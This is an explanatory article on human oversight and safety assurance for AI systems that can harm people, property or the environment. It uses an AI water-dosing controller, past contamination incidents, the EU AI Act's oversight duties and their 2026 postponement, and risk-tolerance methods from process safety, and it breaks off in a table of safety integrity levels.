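# Human control and safety assurance for AI systems that can harm people, property or the environment

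## What human control and safety assurance are

Human control and safety assurance are the two main safeguards against physical harm from AI systems. Human control is any arrangement that lets a person approve, correct, take over or stop a system. Safety assurance is the work of using evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Many of the ideas behind both come from decades of work on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants, and now apply to AI software that steers cars, reads medical scans and runs factories.

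### An AI that doses drinking water

K-water, South Korea's public water company, runs one such system. A water treatment works adds a coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, to make fine particles clump so that they settle or catch in a filter, and chlorine to kill germs. The right dose of coagulant depends on the incoming water. As Shin (2025) explains in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, operators used to choose the dose from laboratory tests, reference tables and experience, and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. The AI reads temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity from sensors, sorts the water into one of ten types, predicts a dose and sets the pump. K-water first tried it at its works in Hwaseong, then extended it to 43 plants.

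If a water treatment plant adds too little coagulant, people can die. In the spring of 1993, storms muddied Lake Michigan, the source of Milwaukee's water. According to *Public Water Supply Contamination* (Marsh, 2023), the staff struggled to find the right dose because the lake water changed quickly, test results came late and they had only months of experience with a new coagulant. The filters let through *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite highly resistant to chlorine. About 403,000 people fell ill and 69 died.

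Too much coagulant does a different kind of damage. In a second summary with the same title, Marsh (2023) describes how a relief driver found nobody on site at the Lowermoor works in Cornwall in 1988 and emptied 20 tonnes of the coagulant aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank. The acidic water stripped lead and copper from the pipes in people's homes, and residents complained of vomiting, joint pains and memory loss. The pollution reached an estimated 20,000 people, according to the Committee on Toxicity's *Report of the COT Subgroup on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2012). BBC News reported in *Camelford water poisoning* that the subgroup later judged lasting harm unlikely, although a coroner had said the incident may have contributed to one woman's death.

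Dosing chemicals can harm rivers too. The Environment Agency's *United Utilities gives back to local environment after polluting river* describes an accident at Rivington in north-west England, where an iron-based dosing solution leaked past a faulty valve into a drain, turned the River Douglas orange and acidic, and killed a large number of brown trout. None of these accidents involved AI, but they show the harm the chemicals can do, and a dosing AI controls the pumps that deliver them.

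### Hazard, risk and safe state

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as badly filtered water on its way to a town. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The guide further divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. All three raised the risk in Milwaukee. A whole district drank the water, a severe storm arrived, and the staff measured the turbidity of the finished water only once every eight hours, the minimum frequency the authorities allowed. More frequent measurement would have lowered the risk even with the same storm and dose, because someone could have closed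 the plant sooner.

In this vocabulary, "safe" means that the remaining risk is tolerable by the current values of society, not that there is no risk. The guide also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Designing the hazard out comes first, then adding guards and protective devices, and last giving users information. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount would be an example of the first. It ranks above a warning in the manual because it also protects people when the manual hasn't been read.

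After the outbreak, Milwaukee fitted every filter with continuous turbidity monitoring, alarms and automatic shutdown. The shutdown is a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk of harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety-related equipment, ties the term to a specific hazardous event and to a safe state, in which the system no longer poses a threat of harm. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such control and protection systems working correctly.

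Choosing the safe state requires thinking through what a shutdown would do. Stopping the flow through a filter is safe, at least until the town's stored water runs out. Switching off the coagulant pump would recreate the Milwaukee hazard, because lake water would keep flowing through the works without treatment.

All of this holds only within the operating conditions for which people designed and approved the system (engineers call these the "operational design domain"). For a dosing AI, they include the range of turbidity and temperature and, less obviously, which chemical is in the tank. Milwaukee switched coagulants in September 1992, seven months before the outbreak. A model trained on doses of the old chemical would have been outside its operating conditions from the day of the switch, even with every sensor reading normally.

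### Two safeguards that need each other

Assurance for the Korean system would include replaying past storms through the model, working out how sensors and pumps can fail, and triggering the automatic shutdown to check that it works. Engineers may present the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator on shift exercises control and can respond to events as they happen.

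Assurance cannot replace control because its evidence covers only conditions that somebody foresaw, and some risk always remains. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems for this reason. Control cannot replace assurance either. Milwaukee's operators could change the coagulant dose or close the plant whenever they chose. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection*, the original medical study, dates the first marked rise in turbidity at the southern works to 23 March and the closure to 9 April, seventeen days later. Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, quotes the investigators as saying that a monitor that helps operators adjust the dose had been installed incorrectly and was not in use. The staff had the authority to act but lacked good information. Human control therefore needs assurance too. Before anyone relies on it,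 somebody has to show that the operator will see the problem in time and has a control that works.

A system has a human in the loop if its output takes effect only after a person approves it, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. K-water's software recalculates every one to five minutes, according to Shin, so an operator who approved every new coagulant dose would face between 288 and 1,440 decisions a day. The Hwaseong plant has humans on the loop instead. According to notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, human involvement in the calculated doses is minimal, and the plant has a staff of 25 who work in teams of four.

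A person in either position has up to four things to do:

- **Approve**: confirm a proposed dose before the pump changes.
- **Correct**: alter one dose and leave the AI running.
- **Take over**: switch to manual and set the doses from laboratory tests, for as long as necessary.
- **Stop**: bring the works to its safe state.

Taking over requires much more skill than a single action such as closing a filter. An operator can close a filter because of one bad reading, but taking over means doing the whole job that people did before automation, usually at a difficult moment.

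Human oversight is a narrower term than human control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained these people, so a passer-by who notices brown water is not an overseer. Several people may share the work. For example, an operator may watch tonight's doses while an engineer looks for slow changes over months. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an operator who watches the screen attentively but never catches a bad dose is not overseeing the system effectively.

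Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. The first is handover, in which the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence and a person takes over, understanding the situation well enough to do so safely. The second is error detection, which is harder because the AI gives no sign of a problem. The person has to notice a bad output, such as a wrong dose, and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the person and machine together do better than either would alone. The operator must then override the wrong doses and also leave the right ones alone, since every needless correction reduces the pair's performance. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, makes the second and third aims harder to achieve.

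The definition is a proposal that came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework on paper to four uses, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. This exposed unclear responsibilities but could not show that oversight organised this way prevents harm.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Handover has long been a problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses it mainly in process plants, which are similar to a waterworks. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates everything the designer knows how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that were too difficult or too unusual to program, and must also watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

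Automation then weakens the skills that this duty requires. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how to diagnose faults also fades, since people acquire and keep it by using it. An operator who has only been monitoring also lacks a current understanding of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this, and something is probably already wrong.

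Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. A more basic problem is that the owners want the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, although they installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

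Shin's slides promise "Zero Human Error", and Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, praises the plant for adjusting to storm water without manual intervention. Bainbridge's argument implies that this success deprives operators of practice. Operators learn most about dosing during storms, and a recruit at such a plant might not dose by hand in a storm until the AI fails during one.

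Bainbridge's paper is only a few pages long and draws on other people's studies. It gives no figure for how fast skills decay or how often takeovers fail. Bainbridge does not argue against automation. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She also held that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so the most successful automation, which needs help least often, may require the most operator training.

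### When the automation learns from data

Bainbridge had in mind computers that follow rules. A rule-based dosing controller might hold a table with a dose for each level of turbidity. An engineer can read the table, test each row, and trace a wrong dose to the row that caused it. To build a learned system, engineers collect records (one to three years of them at K-water) and use a training procedure to fit a mathematical function to the data. ISO/IEC's technical report on AI lists several problems this creates for anyone who has to check the result.

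No complete specification gives the right dose for every kind of water the works could receive, and the nearest substitute is a record of what operators did. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, a study of coagulant control, reports that most machine-learning solutions learn from such human judgments, which vary between operators and often err on the high side to be sure of meeting purity standards. A model trained on these judgments learns the operators' tendency to overdose as well as their skill.

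Failures are also hard to predict. Two of the methods on Shin's list for K-water's processes, random forests and nearest neighbours, normally predict by averaging past cases, so they cannot produce a value higher than the highest in the records, even in an extreme storm. Linear regression, which K-water uses for dosing, can predict values beyond the records, but it does so by extending a straight line, even if the chemistry there is not linear. Either kind of model could look excellent on ordinary days. An engineer can work out the limits of these simple methods in advance, but often nobody can say beforehand which inputs will make a large neural network produce a bad output.

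The system's behaviour can also change. A fixed model may drift, growing less accurate as the river changes or a sensor gets dirty. Retraining may fix that, but it can alter doses in conditions where the old model did well, and the earlier tests no longer describe the system in use. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists drifting process models among the significant risks of using AI to run essential services. Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* reports that the guidance also warns that people may lose skills if they rely too much on AI. Bainbridge's problem therefore also applies to learned systems, whose operators have even less information for judging whether the machine is right.

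### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking that they built it as specified, and validate it by checking that it is fit for its use. Suppose the specification for a dosing model requires its doses to stay close to those the operators chose on days left out of the training data. A model could pass that test and still overdose if the operators had overdosed too. To validate the model, engineers would check whether the water stays clear across the whole range of operating conditions, with the real sensors and the people who will be on shift.

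Milwaukee's southern water works met its specification, but the specification was not good enough to protect the people who drank the water. Investigators quoted by Create Digital found that water-quality measurements there were within the required limits throughout. A learned system's specification is even less complete, so assuring its safety depends more on validation.

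## What the law requires and which systems it covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (the body that places a system on the market) must design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer (the body that uses the system) must put suitable people in charge. As of December 2026, neither duty applies, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both. The regulation also reworded the definition that determines which systems are high-risk.

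### Article 14, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define that word. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee (second paragraph, consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Providers must also meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness, and oversight matters most where risks persist after they have done so.

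*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea of human oversight to an expert group that advised the European Commission. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several and thought that intensive testing could make up for limited human supervision. A 2020 Commission white paper then gave examples of oversight. A person could validate each output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or watch the system and disable it if necessary. Designers could also build in limits beyond which the system hands the decision to a person. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to monitor and stop a system, but it does not generally require a person to validate each output before it takes effect.

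Article 14(3) requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some of them into the product where technically feasible and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For a water-dosing controller, the provider might build in a manual switch and a cap on the dose, and specify that the deployer's night shift repeat a laboratory test every few hours. Griesel and Matschak note that proportionality leaves less freedom than it seems to, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems.

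The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

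For an operator at a waterworks, (a) would include knowing which coagulant was used in the model's training data, and (c) would include knowing whether a displayed dose is a prediction or the dose the pump is delivering. Ability (e) depends on the designer choosing a suitable safe state, which requires more than stopping a pump.

Ability (d) assumes that an operator who decides not to use the controller can dose by hand, but Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice this needs. Ability (b) is an even weaker safeguard, because someone who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong dose when tired.

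*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of contract penalties for AI oversight, states that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. A system with a person on the loop can therefore comply as well as one with a person in the loop. The exception is Article 14(5), which requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. No comparable requirement exists for systems that could injure someone. A European standard on oversight, still in draft, should eventually add detail.

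### What the deployer must do

Article 26 places duties on the deployer that the designer cannot fulfil. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

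Authority is easy to overlook in that list. A trained operator who needs a manager's permission to leave automatic mode lacks that authority, even if the software lets them switch modes. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, and it sets no minimum number of overseers or maximum number of systems per person.

The 2026 Regulation did not change these duties, but it weakened a more general one. Article 4 used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council cited the burden on smaller companies as a reason. For high-risk systems, Article 26's competence requirement remains the stricter rule.

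### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of product law or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have EU safety legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). The AI is still high-risk if the manufacturer may skip the outside check by following harmonised standards. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Many of these concern rights, as in hiring or credit, but one concerns safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

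For physical harm, coverage depends largely on the term "safety component". A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The original Act did not define a safety function. Since July 2026 a component fulfils one if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Recital 7 of the Regulation excludes systems intended solely for functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. The European Parliament and Council explain there that the old wording was unclear and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified.

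A recital only explains a law, so the legislators also put the exclusion into a new Article 6(1a). Article 6(1b) limits the exclusion by providing that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The way a provider describes its system can therefore take it outside the purpose test but not the failure test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), which predate the Regulation but use the same two tests, assess purpose from the provider's documents and danger from the system's architecture and failure modes. Failure includes wrong outputs, lost availability, late responses and drift, and the danger must be more than theoretical.

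The new paragraphs leave it unclear whether the law covers a system that endangers only property. The definition covers property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An efficiency program that could burn down an unstaffed warehouse without endangering anyone appears to meet the definition, but Article 6(1a) may exclude it.

### Three systems under the two tests

Suppose a European waterworks buys a dosing controller like K-water's. The controller passes the purpose test if its instructions describe it as a barrier against parasites, but not if the provider sells it as a way to save chemicals. The failure test concerns what happens in a storm, and Milwaukee is evidence that too little coagulant can kill. The provider might reply that an independent turbidity monitor would close the filters first. The Commission accepts this kind of reply in some cases, such as a tool that predicts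 maintenance needs on gas pipelines where existing safety systems keep working independently, which its draft guidelines exclude, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. For the waterworks, the strength of the reply depends on how reliable the monitor is.

Water supply comes under Annex III, where "safety component" has a narrower meaning under the draft guidelines. McCann FitzGerald report that the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, that systems which only optimise are excluded, and that the deployer must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same dosing controller could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but not at a small town's. It may also fail the physical-integrity test, because a wrong dose can make customers ill without damaging the pipes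 or filters. Under Recital 55 of the Act, safety components of infrastructure are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, a description that fits a fire alarm better than a dosing controller.

However, the European Commission cites an AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as an example of a safety component. Article 6(1b), which came after the draft guidelines, makes no exception for infrastructure. The controller is probably high-risk if a designated entity uses it and no independent safeguard removes the danger, but a provider could reasonably dispute this until the Commission or a court settles it.

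The surgical device is easier to classify. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. Software that stops a robotic arm near a major blood vessel passes the purpose test. Software that guides the instrument to speed up the operation does not, but it passes the failure test because a wrong movement can cut the patient. EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess such a robot, so Article 6(1) applies. A program on the same robot that files video recordings would normally pass neither test.

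A factory energy optimiser decides when compressors, ovens and fans run, to reduce the electricity bill. It does not meet the purpose test, and whether it meets the other test depends on what equipment it can switch. The European Commission discusses a similar system, an AI that optimises combustion in household gas appliances, which is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. By the same reasoning, an optimiser that can turn down the fans that clear solvent vapour from a paint shop is a safety component, while one that only moves the charging of forklift batteries to cheaper hours probably is not. To be high-risk, the paint-shop optimiser must also be part of a product that Annex I covers and that needs third-party assessment. Software that a factory buys to manage a whole site may not be part of such a product.

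| System | Purpose test | Failure test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-dosing controller | Depends on the purpose the provider states | Passes unless an independent safeguard removes the danger | Probably high-risk at a designated critical entity, but disputable |
| AI that guides or limits a surgical robot | Passes if it exists to prevent injury | Passes | High-risk |
| Factory energy optimiser | Fails | Depends on what it can switch | Usually not high-risk |

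### Later dates, and separate rules for machinery

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and a year later to AI in products. The Regulation moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council argue that the technical standards were late, that member states had not set up their authorities in time, and that complying without either would have cost companies much more.

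The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the EU published the rigorous guidance industry had asked for in the same week that it postponed the deadlines. As a result, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts between buyers and sellers will determine whether the human fallback is real until late 2027, if anything does. This slightly overstates the gap for medical devices and drinking water, which have their own safety laws, but those laws rarely address what a person overseeing AI can do.

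The transitional rule in Article 111 provides a stronger argument against the delay. If one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider may keep selling units of the same design with no new obligations until it changes the design significantly. A surgical AI launched in July 2028 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years, and each month of delay allows more models to qualify for this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital settles whether retraining a model on new data is a significant design change, and retraining may be the only change anyone ever makes to a dosing controller.

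Besides delaying the requirements for machinery, the Regulation moved the EU's machinery law from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly. The laws on cars, aircraft and trains were already in Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

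The argument for the move is that a manufacturer of, say, a robotic press would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws, and that people who know machines should write the rules for them. The European Parliament and Council insist on a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But that protection depends on requirements that the Commission had not yet written when the Regulation passed, and those requirements need not reflect Article 26. A factory could therefore receive a press designed for effective oversight and have no AI-specific duty to give anyone the authority to override it. EU workplace law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to train people who use work equipment.

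### Where the environment comes in

The definition of a safety component refers to persons and property but not the environment. Article 14 likewise directs oversight at health, safety and fundamental rights, although Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims. The European Commission suggests in its draft that the definition excludes public interests beyond health, safety and fundamental rights. In one of the draft's examples, an AI that decides where to spray farm chemicals may be a safety component because people could be standing nearby, but the draft does not mention harm to nearby streams.

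Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. However, only providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents, so including environmental harm has limited effect. If an AI controller had released the iron solution that killed the trout in the River Douglas, the harm could have counted as a serious incident. But a system that threatens only wild fish is not a safety component, so its provider would have had no duty to report it under the Act. Even for high-risk systems in water and energy, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*, providers need to report only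 fundamental-rights incidents under the Act, in addition to the reports that other laws require.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines an AI incident more broadly, though its definition creates no legal duties. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to health, property, communities or the environment. The harm need not be serious and the system need not be high-risk, so the dead trout would count. The OECD uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. In engineering, a hazard is instead a state of the system.

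### Other countries' laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including energy supply, drinking water production, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. A water-dosing controller is therefore much easier to classify as high-impact in Korea than as high-risk in the EU, because there is no need to decide whether it is a "component". The surgical device is also within a listed area, but a factory that only manages its own consumption seems to be in none. The Act requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI, along with risk management, user protection and documentation, but has no equivalent of Article 14's five abilities. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based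 on it. Whether that includes a utility that uses a model only inside its own works is open to argument.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and providers classify their own systems before use. High-risk systems are those that may do significant harm to life, health or other protected interests. One of the law's general principles is that people keep control of AI systems and can intervene, whereas the EU's oversight duty applies to high-risk systems.

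The United States has no general federal law of this kind and relies on sector regulators. The Food and Drug Administration reviews surgical devices, with or without AI. Federal rules adopted after the Milwaukee outbreak require large water treatment plants that filter surface water to remove at least 99 percent of *Cryptosporidium* and to monitor each filter's turbidity continuously. These requirements apply whether a person or a model chose the dose. They protect people better than Article 14 in one respect, because they regulate the water people drink, but they do not require that the operator be able to tell when the model is wrong. A factory energy optimiser would usually go into use without review by any regulator.

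A British government white paper of 2023 gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. They do not include human oversight, and the white paper did not make any of them a statutory duty, so regulators rely on older law. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. It does not mention AI, but it covers badly supervised machines. Under pollution law, a company that poisons a river is likewise liable, whatever software it used.

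### Green's objection

Laws that require human oversight depend on people being able to provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared such policies with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence shows people do not reliably catch the errors and biases that the policies rely on them to catch.

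If that is right, a duty of oversight can do harm. A rule that a person must oversee an error-prone system can reassure an agency that had doubts about it, so the agency adopts a system it might otherwise have rejected. When an error gets through, the person who was supposed to catch it is the obvious one to blame. Green argues that the rule creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their algorithms do.

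Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The argument needs adjusting for physical systems, because a water plant operator sees the turbidity of the filtered water within hours, whereas a judge may never learn that a prediction was wrong. Some evidence comes from medicine, which is closer to physical harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

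One reply is that the AI Act anticipates the problem, because it requires effective oversight, mentions automation bias and treats oversight as a supplement to requirements on the system itself. Another is that overseers fail for reasons that organisations can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second, which would make Article 26 at least as important as the stop button. Both replies have merit, but they show only that good oversight is possible, and Green objects that policies take it for granted.

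*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defends oversight differently, holding that it also serves dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people trust an AI system more when they know a human is involved. For a system that can injure people, the point about trust supports Green's argument, because the extra trust is misplaced if the overseer cannot catch the system's errors.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Both would then go to public review. The AI Act partly does this by requiring providers to document an assessment of the oversight measures their systems need. But Article 14 does not require anyone to test those measures with the people who will use them. A waterworks could run such a test by inserting wrong doses into a simulated storm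 and counting how many the night shift corrects.

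## Deciding how much human control a hazard needs

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to risk, but gives no method for deciding how much human control a particular hazard needs. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries have one. They check whether a person would have time to prevent the harm. Then they estimate how often harm would still occur, given that people and equipment sometimes fail, and compare that estimate with the highest frequency they will tolerate.

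### The time budget

A person can prevent harm only if five steps together take less time than the hazard takes to cause it:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + system response < time until harm

System response is the time the machinery takes to carry out a command. Suppose an AI sets the dose of alkali that neutralises a factory's acidic wastewater, and that after a wrong dose the water takes 20 minutes to pass through a last basin and reach the river. A meter in the basin sounds an alarm, and the operator notices it after 3 minutes. The operator needs 6 minutes to work out what is wrong, 2 to decide to close the outlet and 2 to reach the control, and the gate takes 3 minutes to shut. That totals 16 minutes, leaving 4 to spare. If the operator has to phone a manager for permission and the call takes 5 minutes, the acid reaches the river. If the factory relied on a laboratory sample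 every eight hours instead of a meter, detection alone could take hours.

Britain's fuel industry adopted this reasoning after an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) divides an operator's response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, and requires the operator to complete all four while an accident can still be prevented. In one example, a tank 20 metres high fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic shutdown takes two minutes to stop the flow, during which the level rises 8 centimetres. An operator responding to an alarm takes five minutes, during which the level rises 20 centimetres. The designer sets the shutdown 8 centimetres below the rim and the operator's alarm 20 centimetres below that. A slower operator would need a lower alarm, so the tank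 would hold less fuel.

Estimates of these times made at a desk tend to be too short. The Process Safety Leadership Group says that assessment teams often consider the right response obvious, and asks them to think of new operators and of experienced ones who have never met the alarm. It also advises teams to be cautious about claiming any benefit from an alarm if the operator may have to consult a supervisor first. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a conference paper, describes a method that estimates decision time and action time separately. This helps because a faster valve doesn't shorten the time an operator needs to work out which valve to close.

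### What the draft European standard covers

The EU's data protection supervisor considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect (EDPS, 2025). A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, treats the time available as a separate topic. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft in English on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. According to the British notice of the draft, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft does not give them a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only a finished standard cited in the EU's Official Journal does that.

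The contents list, which DIN publishes free of charge, covers identifying risk scenarios, then the "reaction timeframe", then selecting and documenting measures. It names three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. At the wastewater works, an engineer carries out a retrospective review by reading last month's dosing records. This could reveal that the AI has been using slightly more alkali each week, but it could not stop tonight's acid. Answering the basin alarm is an alert-triggered intervention by the operator. With continuous monitoring, someone would watch the doses as they change. They may detect a problem a few minutes sooner, but they would be subject to Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention.

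Two other headings in the list cover cases where the budget fails. One is "overload and conflict". Suppose the operator in the example also looks after a second basin, and both alarms sound at once. Diagnosis, decision and action take 10 minutes for each basin. If the operator handles the basins one after the other, the second gate starts to close after 23 minutes and is shut after 26, which is 6 minutes too late. Each basin passes the test when assessed alone, so an assessment has to count everything the same person may have to do at the same time.

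The other heading is "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". If a robot arm can hit a worker within half a second, nobody can diagnose a fault and press a button in time, so protection must come from the design or an automatic trip (a device that detects danger and shuts the process down). A person may still review near misses afterwards. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, concludes more generally in a non-binding guide that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding its verification and governance must be.

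The draft international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring of AI systems for all types of organisation. It offers only guidance, whereas the European draft also contains requirements.

None of this determines how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It covers environmental damage only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider following the standard could therefore set a strict limit on acid in a river that supplies drinking water but no limit for a river that doesn't.

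### A tolerable frequency of harm

British regulators of chemical sites publish thresholds for tolerable risk. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016) covers major accidents to the environment and accepts a scheme that grades them from A, the least serious, to D. A grade C accident is an intolerable risk if it is expected once in 10,000 years or more often, and a broadly acceptable one if it is expected once in a million years or less often. Between these thresholds, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

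These frequencies cover all the accidents at a site that could harm the same river or other "receptor", so a single hazard may use only part of the allowance. If the site has 20 possible grade C accidents, the COMAH Competent Authority suggests dividing the thresholds by 20 as a first check. An AI supplier who knows only its own product cannot do this calculation, so the company that runs the site has to do it.

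Next, engineers work out how much protection the hazard needs. If an uncontrolled fault would pollute the river once every two years and the company tolerates this only once in 1,000 years, the safeguards must together reduce the frequency 500-fold. These can be any mix of people and equipment, provided each is reliable enough to deliver its share of that reduction.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades the reliability of safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511 applies the same levels to the process industries. For a safety function that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

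| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
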